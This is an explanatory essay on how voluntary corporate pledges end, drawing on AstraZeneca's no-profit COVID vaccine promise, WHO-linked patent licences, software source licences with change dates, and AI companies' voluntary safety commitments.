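# How voluntary corporate pledges end: expiry conditions in no-profit and safety commitments

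## Pledges, and the ways a pledge can end

Companies sometimes promise to give up profit, or to restrict their own conduct, until a stated condition is met. In April 2020 the drug company AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford agreed to work on a coronavirus vaccine without profit for as long as the pandemic lasted, with buyers paying only the costs of production and distribution (University of Oxford, 2020). The AI developer OpenAI (2025) published terms under which it would continue paying its investor Microsoft a share of its revenue until it achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. There is no agreed test for AGI. Six months later OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would instead run through 2030, regardless of its technological progress.

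Under at least one manufacturing contract, AstraZeneca itself decided whether the pandemic was over and had a duty to act in good faith, according to The Hill's *AstraZeneca’s no-profit pledge for vaccine has expiration date*. OpenAI would declare that AGI had arrived, and a panel of independent experts would verify the declaration. In both arrangements, the company that first decided whether the end had come stood to gain from it, because AstraZeneca could then charge more and OpenAI could stop paying.

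A pledge is a public promise that a company makes without any legal duty to make it. The company is the promisor, and the beneficiary is the person or body the pledge is meant to help, who has usually paid nothing for it. The ending condition is the date, event or judgement that ends the pledge under its own terms; lawyers call the provision that sets it out a sunset clause. OpenAI's revenue share is a commercial bargain rather than a pledge, since Microsoft negotiated for it. It is still a useful comparison, because its ending condition was structured like those in many pledges and both sides had money and lawyers. They removed the vague event from the condition. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty", said a person familiar with Microsoft's position in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). The beneficiary of a pledge seldom has anything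 to give up in return, and so must accept whatever condition the promisor wrote.

### Expiry, retraction, amendment, silent lapse and breach

Suppose a company called Larkfield makes an antiviral drug and promises to sell it at cost "until the outbreak is over". The infection dies out, and Larkfield raises its price. The pledge has expired, meaning it ended because its ending condition was met. Buyers may dislike the new price, but Larkfield hasn't broken its promise.

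Now suppose that cases are still climbing when Larkfield announces that it can't afford to go on and withdraws the offer. This is a retraction, because Larkfield openly takes back its promise early, without claiming that the outbreak has ended. If Larkfield instead keeps the pledge but rewrites it, so that only poor countries buy at cost, or so that the offer stops at the end of next year even if the outbreak continues, that is an amendment. An amendment can also widen or lengthen a pledge, but one that removes most of what the company promised amounts to a retraction.

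In a silent lapse, Larkfield announces nothing. It removes the page with the promise from its website and charges a higher price on new invoices, and a hospital learns of the change when it places an order. In a breach, Larkfield charges more than cost while the pledge is still in force by its own terms, and may even be advertising the pledge at the time.

The awkward case is when Larkfield declares the outbreak over and raises the price while the wards are still full. To judge whether it kept its pledge, we first need to know who was entitled to decide that the outbreak was over. If the pledge made Larkfield the judge (a self-judged condition, which holds when the promisor says it holds), the pledge has formally expired, even if it looks like a retraction to the patients. If the pledge left the decision to a body Larkfield doesn't control (an outside trigger), and that body hasn't declared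 the outbreak over, raising the price is a breach. If the pledge named no judge, Larkfield can call the price rise an expiry and its critics can call it a breach.

Lapse and breach are also hard to see from outside. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the promises on testing, security and openness that sixteen AI companies made to the US government from July 2023 onwards. They scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what it had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. For protecting model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. But a zero meant only that the researchers found no public document showing compliance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have kept its word and published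 nothing, and nobody had set up a mechanism to check whether it had.

Price pledges are also hard to verify. Doctors Without Borders called AstraZeneca's commitment "an empty promise" unless outsiders could get the data to substantiate it, because a buyer who can't see the costs can't tell whether the company is making a profit. Sometimes a later review shows that companies have weakened their commitments. According to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a third-party review found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

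### What a beneficiary can do about it

Whether a beneficiary can enforce a pledge depends mostly on its legal form. A press statement, on its own, gives the beneficiary little beyond the power to complain in public. Courts in some countries, however, will hold a company to a promise if someone reasonably relied on it, meaning they acted on it in a way that leaves them worse off if the company breaks it. A regulator may also step in. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* relays the argument that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could punish AI companies that fail to live up to their published commitments, but concedes that the commitments' enforceability "remains to be seen". Even if the argument is right, the agency decides whether to act, and a disappointed beneficiary can only ask it to.

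A contract is stronger than a pledge for its parties. If one side breaks it, the other can sue for compensation, or sometimes for an order to perform, but a patient who didn't sign it usually can't. The British government had such a contract with AstraZeneca for 100 million doses of the Oxford vaccine at no profit. In return, the government agreed to pay in advance and to protect AstraZeneca against certain claims by third parties.

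A licence is permission to use something that another person owns, typically a patent or know-how. When the promisor receives the licence, the owner can make the promise one of its terms, and can sue or perhaps end the licence if the promisor breaks the promise. Oxford wrote the no-profit term into AstraZeneca's licence, as a former head of research at the company told the UK's Covid-19 inquiry (Pangalos (2025), in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Mene Pangalos*). When the promisor instead grants the licence, the user can cite that permission in defence against a later infringement suit by the promisor.

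Finally, a company can put a promise in its charter, the founding document that sets its purpose and powers. Shareholders can often sue to enforce the charter, and so can a public official if the company is a charity, but outside beneficiaries generally can't. The people who control enough votes can usually change the charter.

In a contract or a licence, "until the outbreak is over" is a condition subsequent, an event that ends a duty already running. Someone who lets a friend live in the spare room rent-free "until you find a job" has set one. (A condition precedent is an event that must happen before a duty starts, as when a buyer owes nothing until a regulator approves the drug.) In court, the party that claims a condition subsequent has ended its duty will generally have to prove the event, so Larkfield would need evidence that the outbreak was over before it could charge more. If Larkfield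 has made only a press statement, it may never have to prove this in court, and can announce that the outbreak is over and raise the price.

### Six ending conditions

Larkfield could have worded its pledge's expiry condition in several other ways. One wording refers to a public health emergency of international concern (a "WHO emergency"), which the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares and ends.

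| Ending condition | Larkfield's wording | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | "until 31 December 2027" | Nobody needs to | The outbreak outlasts the date, or ends long before it |
| Event declared by an outside body | "until the WHO emergency ends" | The WHO's director-general | The WHO acts for its own purposes, and may end the emergency while patients still need cheap doses |
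| Event declared by the promisor | "until we judge that the outbreak is over" | Larkfield | Larkfield earns more the sooner it says so |
| Milestone certified by a panel | "until independent experts certify that the outbreak is over" | The panel, perhaps only once Larkfield asks it | The test is vague, or the parties fight over who sits on the panel |
| Replacement by law | "until a law on drug prices takes effect" | Legislators, then whoever interprets the law | The law never comes, or covers half the ground |
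| Conduct of rivals | "as long as our competitors sell at cost" | Rivals by what they do, Larkfield by how it reads them | One company's defection releases all the others |

Real agreements combine these conditions. The AstraZeneca manufacturing contract set the no-profit period to end on 1 July 2021 unless the company considered that the pandemic was continuing. A date can also work in the beneficiary's favour as a long-stop date, on which a pledge ends or comes up for review if no other ending condition has been met. Under the October 2025 terms between OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

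When a pledge ends on a set date or on an outside body's decision, people can't argue for long about whether the condition has been met. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* contrasts AGI with the "non-debatable triggers" common in deals over medical treatments, such as whether the US Food and Drug Administration has approved a product by a certain date. But these clear conditions fit the purpose of a pledge poorly. The end date of a drug pledge, such as 31 December 2027, stands in for the end of the need, and the two may be years apart.

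Replacement by law is a much less firm end condition than an outside trigger, though it sounds just as firm. According to The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". That wording leaves open whose regulations count and who decides what "substantially" means. Lawyers saw the timing problem at once. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* called it an open question when federal regulators would act, at a time when the European Union was still negotiating its own AI law. Three years later, the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) judged that the United States had moved further from governing AI systems. A pledge that waits for a law may therefore stay in force on paper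 for a very long time while the officials who asked for it leave office, which seems to make it prone to silent lapse.

The evidence is thinner for conditions that depend on rivals. *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), published by The AI Downside, an anonymous and openly critical site, reports that OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it lower its own safety standards if a competitor ships first. A reasonable argument for such a clause is that one developer's restraint protects people less, and disadvantages that developer more, when another goes ahead regardless. But the least careful company in the field then sets the standard for every company with a similar clause.

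### Why companies promise, and why they set limits

Partners can demand a pledge. In a statement for AstraZeneca that the company's lawyers first drafted, Pangalos says that Oxford made clear from their earliest conversations that it wanted broad and equitable access, that the company shared the aim, and that the no-profit terms followed. Nick Dearden of Global Justice Now, who was campaigning against the company, more harshly called the pledge "the most Oxford could get from a manufacturer playing hardball" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021). Although the two men were on opposing sides, both describe Oxford as wanting more than an ordinary commercial deal, and that much is probably safe to believe.

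Pledges can also weaken calls for regulation. The White House presented the 2023 commitments as an immediate measure ahead of a longer push for laws in Congress, according to Fortune (2023). Opinions differ on whether such a stopgap brings legislation closer or makes it seem less urgent. The Cato Institute sees it as an advantage of the 2026 voluntary commitments that they may ease some of the concerns behind demands for further rules. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law". Their disagreement is mainly over whether reducing the pressure for regulation is desirable.

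Pledging together may also make it easier for companies to cooperate. Under the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, they will meet regularly to set safety standards, and Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this could ease the antitrust worries that had hindered cooperation.

Staff are another audience for pledges. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause in AI development, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for a slowdown themselves. This sequence is consistent with the idea that employees can push a company into public commitments, but doesn't prove it. Reputation is the most obvious motive and the hardest to isolate, because a company that acts from conviction will issue much the same statement as one that wants good press. Wang and colleagues warn that a public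 commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

Companies put time limits on pledges partly because a board can estimate the expense of selling at cost for a year and defend it to shareholders, but cannot do so for an indefinite period. The case for special terms also ends when the emergency does. A less flattering reason is that much of the public credit for a pledge arrives on the day of the announcement, while the expense builds up over the years, so a company can shorten the pledge and probably lose little of the credit. The limit can also differ between buyers. When AstraZeneca turned to for-profit orders in November 2021, low-income countries could still buy the vaccine at cost, as Fortune (2021) reported, because the agreement with Oxford did not set that end date for them.

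## Endings fixed in advance or declared by an outside body

Patent owners who offered free licences to fight COVID-19 had to say when the offers would end, and many left that to the WHO. The legal scholar Jorge Contreras tabulated twelve of the more prominent offers, six of which had an end date that depended on a WHO announcement. Three of the six referred to the end of the WHO emergency and three to the end of the pandemic. The WHO announced the end of its emergency in May 2023, but it had no procedure for announcing the end of the pandemic.

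### How a WHO emergency starts and stops

The International Health Regulations, rules on the cross-border spread of disease that bind nearly every country, give the WHO's director-general the power to declare an emergency. An event qualifies if it is extraordinary, puts other countries at risk by spreading, and may need a coordinated international response. The director-general consults a committee of outside experts but makes the decision alone. In July 2022, most members of the mpox committee opposed declaring an emergency, but the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one.

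According to Gavi's *COVID-19 is no longer a Public Health Emergency of International Concern*, such an emergency is the strongest global alert the WHO can formally make. It lets the director-general issue temporary recommendations to governments, for example on travel. These lapse after three months unless he renews them, so the committee that advises him meets regularly and can consider at each meeting whether the emergency should continue. He both declares and ends an emergency after hearing the committee.

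Tedros declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020 and ended it on 5 May 2023, more than 39 months later (Fletcher, *BREAKING! WHO Declares End to COVID-19 Global Health Emergency*, 2023). He had a case for ending it sooner, since by mid-December 2022 weekly deaths had fallen to about 10,000, a fifth of their level at the peak of the Omicron wave (Fortune, 2023). Yet he kept the emergency in place after the committee's fourteenth meeting in January 2023. When the committee recommended ending it in May, its members cited falling deaths, fewer hospital and intensive care admissions, and high population immunity (Pharmaceutical Market Europe, *WHO declares end to COVID-19 global public health emergency*, 2023).

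"Pandemic", by contrast, is an epidemiological term for how widely a disease has spread, and Gavi notes that the WHO does not officially declare when a pandemic starts or ends. Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, but this gave him no new powers and created no formal status for him to end later. It is also hard to see which day he could have picked, because a respiratory virus that has reached every continent tends to stay. When he ended the emergency, Tedros said this one was "here to stay" and still killing people.

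Influenza had been an exception. The WHO used a scale of pandemic phases for influenza, and in August 2010 it announced that the H1N1 pandemic was over. Its advisers had first weighed how active the virus was worldwide, which strains were circulating and how many people were immune (Najera, 2023, *When Will the COVID-19 Pandemic Be Declared Over?*). A lawyer who drafted a COVID-19 licence in early 2020 might reasonably have expected a similar announcement.

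Governments have since partly closed this gap. Amendments to the Regulations, which they adopted in June 2024 and which took effect for most countries in September 2025, create a formal category called a "pandemic emergency". This is a WHO emergency over a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- The disease is spreading widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
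- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action, involving whole governments and societies.

The director-general declares and ends a pandemic emergency on a committee's advice, as with any other emergency. Future licences can therefore refer to a pandemic status with an official end date, though patients may still need the drug after that date.

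### Medicine licences that waited for the WHO

Gilead, the American company that makes the antiviral remdesivir, licensed nine manufacturers based in Egypt, India and Pakistan to sell generic versions in 127 countries. Under Gilead's *RDV License Agreement*, manufacturers pay no royalty until the WHO declares the end of the COVID-19 emergency, or until the US Food and Drug Administration or the European Medicines Agency approves "any pharmaceutical product (other than Gilead RDV Product), including a vaccine" against COVID-19, whichever comes first. After that, they can still produce and sell remdesivir, but they owe a royalty of 7% of net sales, or 5% if the WHO approves the quality of their product.

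The approval trigger was met in August 2021, when the FDA gave full approval to Pfizer's vaccine, some twenty months before the WHO ended the emergency. But Gilead (2022) still described the licences as royalty-free in April 2022, and repeated in July that they "currently remain royalty-free". The contract let the parties extend the free period by written agreement, and Gilead could also have chosen not to collect royalties. The trigger set only the earliest date on which Gilead could charge them, and Gilead apparently waited longer than it had to.

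Gilead also described this trigger less clearly in public than in the contract. In Gilead's *Voluntary Licensing Agreements for Remdesivir*, the free period lasts until approval of "a pharmaceutical product other than remdesivir or a vaccine", which a reader could easily take to exclude vaccines. FDAnews' *Gilead Licenses Five Generic Drugmakers to Produce Remdesivir* reported that only a treatment "that is not a vaccine" would end the free period. The manufacturers had the contract and knew that vaccines counted, but anyone who relied on the public version would have expected the free period to continue after vaccines arrived.

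The Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body, obtains licences from drug companies and passes them on to generic manufacturers. In its licences for two COVID-19 pills, Pfizer's Paxlovid and Merck's molnupiravir, the royalty waivers depended only on the WHO emergency. The Medicines Patent Pool (2021) announced that Pfizer would waive royalties in all 95 countries covered "while COVID-19 remains classified as a Public Health Emergency of International Concern". Merck used nearly the same words. Once the emergency ended, Paxlovid manufacturers would owe Pfizer 5% of net sales to public buyers and 10% to commercial ones, according to a summary by the Medicines Patent Pool. Sales in low-income countries would stay free of royalties. The rates for molnupiravir are the same, but Merck's waiver never covered private sales in South Africa or public sales in Thailand, according to the Medicines Patent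 Pool.

Suppose a manufacturer sells $1 million of generic Paxlovid to the health ministry of Kenya, which the licence classes as a lower-middle-income country, and a Pfizer patent covers the sale. The manufacturer owes Pfizer nothing during the emergency. Afterwards it owes $50,000, or $100,000 if the buyer is a private hospital chain instead. It owes nothing on a sale in Malawi, a low-income country, either during the emergency or after it. The manufacturer can keep making the pills after the emergency ends, so the end may raise the price a little but doesn't interrupt the supply.

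The Open COVID Pledge ended much more harshly for the people who used it. A group of lawyers, engineers and researchers launched the pledge in spring 2020, with standard licences that let any company open its patents for use against COVID-19. Amazon, IBM, Intel and Microsoft were among the companies that joined, according to Creative Commons' *PIJIP at American University to Steward the Open COVID Pledge* (2021), and Contreras gives an estimate of about 500,000 pledged patents. Under Open COVID Pledge's *Open COVID License 1.0* (2020), free use "lasts until one year after WHO declares the COVID-19 Pandemic to have ended". Seventeen days later the group published version 1.1. Its patent-only form, Open COVID Pledge's *Open COVID License* (2020), keeps the extra year but runs "in any event not beyond January 1, 2023" unless the patent owner extends it.

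The Open COVID Pledge's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that some companies would probably want more certainty about when the licence would end. It adds that users need notice because they have to stop using the patents, dispose of their stock and perhaps negotiate a paid licence. Once the licence ends, a manufacturer that keeps using a patent without a new licence is infringing it.

Under version 1.1, the extra year had no effect because the long-stop date of 1 January 2023 came four months before the WHO declared the emergency over. Users could therefore lose their permission while the emergency was still in force. If the year had run from the end of the emergency, they would have had until May 2024.

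On a literal reading, version 1.0 of the licence is still running, because the WHO has never declared the pandemic over. A patent owner would argue that everyone plainly meant the end of the emergency, and a court might agree. The dispute may affect few companies, since most could choose version 1.1 or write their own terms. The Open COVID Pledge lists Intel as an adopter of version 1.0, but Intel's own text had a different end date. Mitchell (2020) reproduced that text in *Open COVID Pledge* on 7 April, and it already ended the licence on 1 January 2023.

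Oxford's default terms also ended the permission when the pandemic ended, with no grace period. *Expedited access for COVID-19 related IP*, from the university's licensing company, Oxford University Innovation, offered free, non-exclusive licences for supply at no charge, at cost or at a limited margin, "only for the duration of the pandemic, as defined by the WHO". Anyone who wanted to sell afterwards would need a separate agreement, which Oxford did not guarantee. Another clause allows for a declaration by the WHO "(or other appropriate body)" without naming one, perhaps because the drafters suspected that the WHO would never make the announcement. Stoten (2020), the licensing company's chief operating officer, described the terms as "a default starting position", and AstraZeneca's vaccine licence departed from them, with its own end date.

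The medical-device company Medtronic released the designs, software and patents for one of its ventilators until the end of the WHO-declared emergency or a date in late 2024, whichever came later. (Contreras gives the date as 1 October in his text and 1 December in his table.) The fixed date guaranteed manufacturers a minimum period, and they still had well over a year left when the WHO ended the emergency in May 2023.

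### Software licences that end in the public's favour

Some software companies use a fixed date to end a restriction on the public. An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and sell a program's source code, the text that programmers write and edit. A larger rival can then sell the same program as an online service without paying for its development. The Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB first used in 2016, is a compromise in which the company publishes the code at once, holds back some commercial uses, and commits to opening the code fully later.

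Under this licence, anyone may read, copy and modify the code and run it for testing. To use it in a live business, a customer needs a paid licence or an extra permission that the company has written into the terms. The company also sets a "change date" and names the open-source licence that will apply from then on. If that date is more than four years after the company first publishes that version, the fourth anniversary applies instead.

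HashiCorp moved Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud servers, to the Business Source License in August 2023. The first version under the new terms, Terraform 1.6.0, came out on 4 October 2023. HashiCorp allowed businesses to use it for their own work but not to sell a hosted or embedded version that competed with HashiCorp's paid products. The restriction on 1.6.0 ends on 4 October 2027, when rivals can build a commercial service on it under the Mozilla Public License, an ordinary open-source licence. Version 1.7.0 came out in January 2024 and becomes open in January 2028. The four-year period runs separately for each version, including security fixes, so a rival that waits for the code to open can only use software that is at least four years old.

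Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, introduced the Functional Source License in November 2023. It permits nearly every use except a competing commercial product, and each release moves to a standard open-source licence, Apache or MIT, after two years. If HashiCorp had used it, Terraform 1.6.0 would have become open source on 4 October 2025. The shorter wait matters because old software loses value quickly. The licence is also easier for users to check because the two-year wait is the same for everyone, whereas the Business Source License lets each company choose its own date, extra permission and eventual licence.

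Under both licences, the company grants open-source rights that take effect later on the day it publishes the code, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether a condition holds. IBM bought HashiCorp in 2025, but this didn't change the date on which Terraform 1.6.0 becomes open source. The promise covers only code that is already published, however. Earlier versions of Terraform remained open source, but HashiCorp still restricted the next one.

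### Who gains from delay

When a medicine licence or waiver ends, the promisor regains a right to charge or to exclude, so a delay helps those who rely on the pledge. A delay in ending the restriction in a software licence instead helps the company, because the public has to wait longer for a right that the company had kept.

| Arrangement | What changes at the end | Who gains if the end comes late |
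|---|---|---|
| Gilead's licences and the Medicines Patent Pool licences | Manufacturers start to pay royalties on most sales | Manufacturers and their patients |
| Open COVID Pledge, Oxford's default terms, Medtronic's ventilator licence | Users lose permission | Users |
| Business Source License and Functional Source License | Everyone may use that version commercially | The company that published the code |

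Whether a latest possible date helps or harms the beneficiary depends on who gets the rights when it arrives. The cut-off of 1 January 2023 in the Open COVID licences protected patent owners in case the WHO announcement never came. The four-year limit in the Business Source License protects users, because without it a company could set a change date thirty years away.

Who should worry about an event that never happens also depends on whether the ending returns rights to the promisor or gives them to the public. If the WHO never declares the pandemic over, someone who relies on version 1.0 of the Open COVID License can argue that the patents are still free to use. If a software company promised to open its code when an official body made an announcement, and the announcement never came, users would get nothing.

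A promisor can usually be more generous than its terms require, as Gilead seems to have been, and a software company can open its code early. But an outside trigger or a fixed date prevents the promisor from changing the ending in its own favour. The company may still be able to make the ending matter less. HashiCorp can't postpone the opening of Terraform 1.6.0, but it can put the features that customers want into later versions. Software companies normally do this anyway, so it would be hard to call it bad faith.

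### How well outside triggers work

The advantage of an outside trigger is that the person who decides has no stake in the result. Tedros gained nothing if generic manufacturers began paying Pfizer a 5% royalty, but that independence also meant he had no reason to consider them. The committee's published reasons for ending the emergency concerned deaths, hospital admissions and immunity, not the price of Paxlovid. According to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the WHO recommended that day that countries prepare to authorise vaccines and drugs through their national systems to secure long-term supply. The royalty waivers on two of those drugs ended for many of the same countries that day.

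The harm in that case was probably small, since the royalties were modest and low-income countries paid none on Paxlovid. It would have been greater if the licences had withdrawn permission to manufacture, because manufacturers would then have had to stop production on a date chosen without regard to it. When an outside body's decision ends a pledge, users need a grace period far more if they lose a permission than if they start paying a small fee.

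An outside body may also act later than the promisor would like. In September 2022 Tedros said that the end of the pandemic was "in sight", as Fortune recalled, but he kept the emergency in force for almost eight more months. Patients lost nothing by this, since the waivers on the two pills continued. But a company considering a pledge has to consider how long an emergency can last. The WHO declared one over polio in 2014, and it was still in force in 2025. A company that had waived its royalties "until the polio emergency ends" would have collected none for more than a decade. A promisor may therefore reasonably want a long-stop date, though a date chosen in the first weeks of a crisis can easily fall too early, as the Open COVID licences show.

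Even a regulator's approval, a seemingly exact trigger, left room for argument in Gilead's contract. The FDA allowed the use of Pfizer's vaccine under a temporary emergency authorisation from December 2020, but didn't give full approval until August 2021. The same vaccine received a conditional marketing authorisation in the European Union in December 2020, but the European Commission formally grants such authorisations on the EMA's advice, while the contract refers to approval by the EMA. The date on which Gilead could have begun charging therefore shifts by eight months depending on how one reads the clause. On either date, approval in Washington or Brussels did not make a vaccine available to patients in most of the 127 countries where the manufacturers were selling remdesivir.

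The most basic weakness of relying on an outside body is that there may be none to make the decision. According to Ísland.is' *COVID-19 no longer constitutes a public health emergency* (2023), a notice on the Icelandic government's website, the WHO had declared only seven emergencies since 2005 when the one for COVID-19 ended. Most outbreaks in which people need a cheap drug never reach that level, so a company that wants to help in a smaller one has to find another ending condition. Drafters who sense that the announcement may not come tend to leave room for an unnamed body to decide, as in Oxford's phrase "or other appropriate body". In a dispute, the company that wants its rights back can then propose whichever body has already declared the pandemic over.

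## Endings the company declares itself: AstraZeneca's no-profit promise

AstraZeneca publicly promised to make no profit "during the pandemic" without saying who would decide when the pandemic had ended. It didn't tie the promise to a WHO declaration, and it announced its move to profit almost eighteen months before the WHO ended its emergency.

### The promise and its variations

Oxford and AstraZeneca made the promise when they announced their partnership on 30 April 2020. Oxford and its spin-out Vaccitech, which together held the rights to the underlying technology, also agreed to take no royalties during the pandemic. Any later royalties would go into medical research, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University announces landmark partnership with AstraZeneca* (2020). Both partners therefore expected from the start that the vaccine would eventually make money.

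They repeated the promise many times over the next eight months, but changed its wording. On 4 June 2020 AstraZeneca signed a $750 million agreement with two international vaccine bodies, CEPI and Gavi, to support the manufacture and supply of 300 million doses, and licensed the Serum Institute of India to supply a billion doses to low- and middle-income countries, as AstraZeneca (2020) announced. AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, spoke that day of access across the globe "at no profit" without saying when the promise would end. The University of Oxford (2020) again included the words "during the pandemic" when it described the same agreements. In July, Pangalos made a narrower promise in a statement for a congressional hearing, saying that AstraZeneca would derive no profit under the supply agreements it had made by then.

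Oxford made the broadest promise on 23 November, when the partners announced their first large trial results. It said they had jointly committed to supply the vaccine at no profit everywhere for the duration of the pandemic, and "in perpetuity to low- and middle-income countries". By 30 December, when British regulators authorised the vaccine, AstraZeneca was again promising no profit "for the duration of the pandemic". The Hindu's *Reneging on the ‘no-profit pledge’ to supply Oxford vaccine* (2021) collected several of these statements.

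A middle-income country such as Indonesia could fairly have concluded from Oxford's November statement that it would always be able to buy at cost. Pangalos's sentence alone supported only the narrower conclusion that the existing contracts carried no profit. Nobody had to reconcile the two statements while every buyer was paying the pandemic price.

### A default that ends the pledge

The Oswaldo Cruz Foundation (Fiocruz) is a Brazilian public health institute that makes vaccines for the national health service. It finalised a memorandum of understanding with AstraZeneca on 31 July 2020, according to *Advanced Purchase Agreements for Covid-19 vaccines* (Boulet, 't Hoen and colleagues, 2021), a study for a left-wing group in the European Parliament. Under this agreement, which the Financial Times reported that October, the no-profit period would end on 1 July 2021 unless AstraZeneca extended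 it in good faith.

Under the Brazilian agreement, the no-profit period would end on 1 July 2021 unless AstraZeneca decided that the pandemic was continuing. Press summaries described this as a right to declare the pandemic over as early as July 2021, but the company didn't have to declare anything. The public promise had the opposite default. If AstraZeneca had made no decision by 1 July, its promise to sell at cost "for the duration of the pandemic" would still have applied, since the pandemic was plainly continuing, while the Brazilian agreement would have allowed it to charge more.

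A default of this kind lets the company avoid an awkward announcement. A chief executive who declares a pandemic over in the middle of a wave has to give reasons, and journalists can check those reasons against the number of people in hospital. If the date passes without an announcement, they have no statement to check. In a dispute, the default would probably also have meant that AstraZeneca didn't have to prove the pandemic was over, since it could have cited the date. Fiocruz would have had to argue about what AstraZeneca believed and whether it had acted in good faith.

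Fiocruz had a sensible reason to accept an end date for the no-profit price, because it planned to buy nothing from AstraZeneca afterwards. Fiocruz's *Covid-19 Vaccine* describes a contract for 100.4 million doses at $3.16 each, with no profit margin for either side until 1 July 2021. By then the institute expected to have learned the whole production process, so it could supply Brazil by itself even if the pandemic continued.

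But the plan slipped. In mid-2021 Fiocruz expected to deliver the last of the 100.4 million doses by the end of July, all made with imported active ingredient, Rápido no Ar reported. Fiocruz (2021) was also arranging to import enough ingredient for another 50 million doses in the second half of the year. Under the memorandum, AstraZeneca could have sought a margin on new purchases after 1 July unless it extended the period or agreed to other terms. Fiocruz had accepted an end date based on a production timetable for a vaccine then in trials, and it still needed AstraZeneca when the date came.

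Replying to the Financial Times report, AstraZeneca said it was treating the vaccine as a response to an emergency, "not a commercial opportunity". It said it would seek expert guidance, "including from global organisations", on when the pandemic was over. The company thus promised to consult experts but not to follow their advice. Oxford said that the terms of its agreement with the company were confidential but upheld its commitment to fair access, according to FirstWord Pharma's *AstraZeneca vaccine document shows limit of no-profit pledge* (2020).

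The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) made the sharpest criticism in *AstraZeneca must open books to prove ‘no-profit’ pricing commitment* (2020). It welcomed the promise, but objected that AstraZeneca had given itself the power to end it and could then charge high prices for a vaccine that public money had paid for. The charity was right that AstraZeneca held this power, but less clearly right that every buyer would be exposed to high prices after July 2021, because some other contracts worked differently.

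### What "no profit" meant

A no-profit price covers only the seller's costs, so the meaning of the promise depends on which costs the seller may count. The April 2020 announcement allowed for "the costs of production and distribution". A factory has to pay for failed batches and for managers who divide their time between products, and AstraZeneca also had to teach other manufacturers how to make the vaccine. An accountant could include all of these expenses in the cost of a dose or leave many of them out.

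The *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020), the supply contract that the European Commission signed with AstraZeneca on 27 August, set the price of 300 million doses at their total "Cost of Goods". The Commission would pay €336 million of the estimated cost up front. The member states would pay for putting the vaccine into vials and packaging it, and would pay for distribution on top of the price.

Under these terms, AstraZeneca would make no profit but was also protected from losses. If its costs rose beyond a set level, it had to show evidence, and the two sides would then agree on a remedy, such as fewer doses or a higher price per dose. This seems fair for a company that had agreed to earn nothing, but it moved most of the risk of overspending to the buyers, and a seller that can recover its costs has less reason to keep them down.

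The definition of "Cost of Goods" runs over two pages and was blacked out in the version of the contract that the Commission published in January 2021. The Italian broadcaster RAI later released the full contract. The definition shows which costs AstraZeneca could count, but outsiders would need the company's records to find out how much it had spent.

Médecins Sans Frontières also drew attention to a report that AstraZeneca could charge up to 20% more than the cost of producing the vaccine. The charity's policy adviser, Roz Scourse, called this "20% profits", which may be too quick. An addition of 20% to production costs could be pure profit, or it could pay for overheads and for the distribution that the April announcement had expressly allowed. The amount at stake is large enough to matter. If Fiocruz's price of $3.16 had included such an addition, about 53 cents of it would have been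 the addition, or some $53 million over the whole order. (Fiocruz said that its price contained no profit margin, which doesn't settle whether it contained a charge for overheads.)

The Commission could check the promise by having an international accounting firm audit the cost of the doses, and AstraZeneca and its subcontractors had to hand over the relevant documents. The common complaint that nobody could verify the promise is therefore overstated. But the right to audit belonged to the Commission, and charities and health ministries outside the EU could not use it. In July 2021, almost a year after the signing, Boulet and colleagues were still urging the Commission to verify the no-profit claim and publish the result.

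AstraZeneca also received benefits that don't appear in the price of a dose. European governments agreed to pay claims over side effects above a certain limit, and an EU official linked this protection to the low price, according to Reuters reporting in the World Economic Forum's *COVID-19* (2020). Without it, a manufacturer would have to insure against such claims or carry the risk itself. Boulet and colleagues add that the companies kept the manufacturing capacity that governments had helped to fund, along with all the patents and know-how. AstraZeneca could gain in these ways and still keep its promise, which was not to profit from selling doses during the pandemic.

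It was also unclear whose profits the promise covered. The Serum Institute made the same vaccine under licence from AstraZeneca. According to The Hindu, the institute charged the Indian government about $2.74 a dose for an initial order, Bangladesh $4, and South Africa $5.25. South Africa, which had hosted one of the vaccine's trials, was paying nearly twice the Indian price. Production costs can't explain much of that gap, because the same company made the doses. The newspaper counted this as another broken promise, though AstraZeneca could answer that its promise covered only its own profits.

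AstraZeneca's *Year to date and Q3 2021 results* (2021) also records, in a note, $80 million due from the Serum Institute and an equal charge for what AstraZeneca owed as a result under its licence from Oxford's licensing company. The note doesn't specify the kind of payment, so it doesn't prove that Oxford took royalties early. But it suggests that the finances of the promise were more complicated than a price covering only production and distribution.

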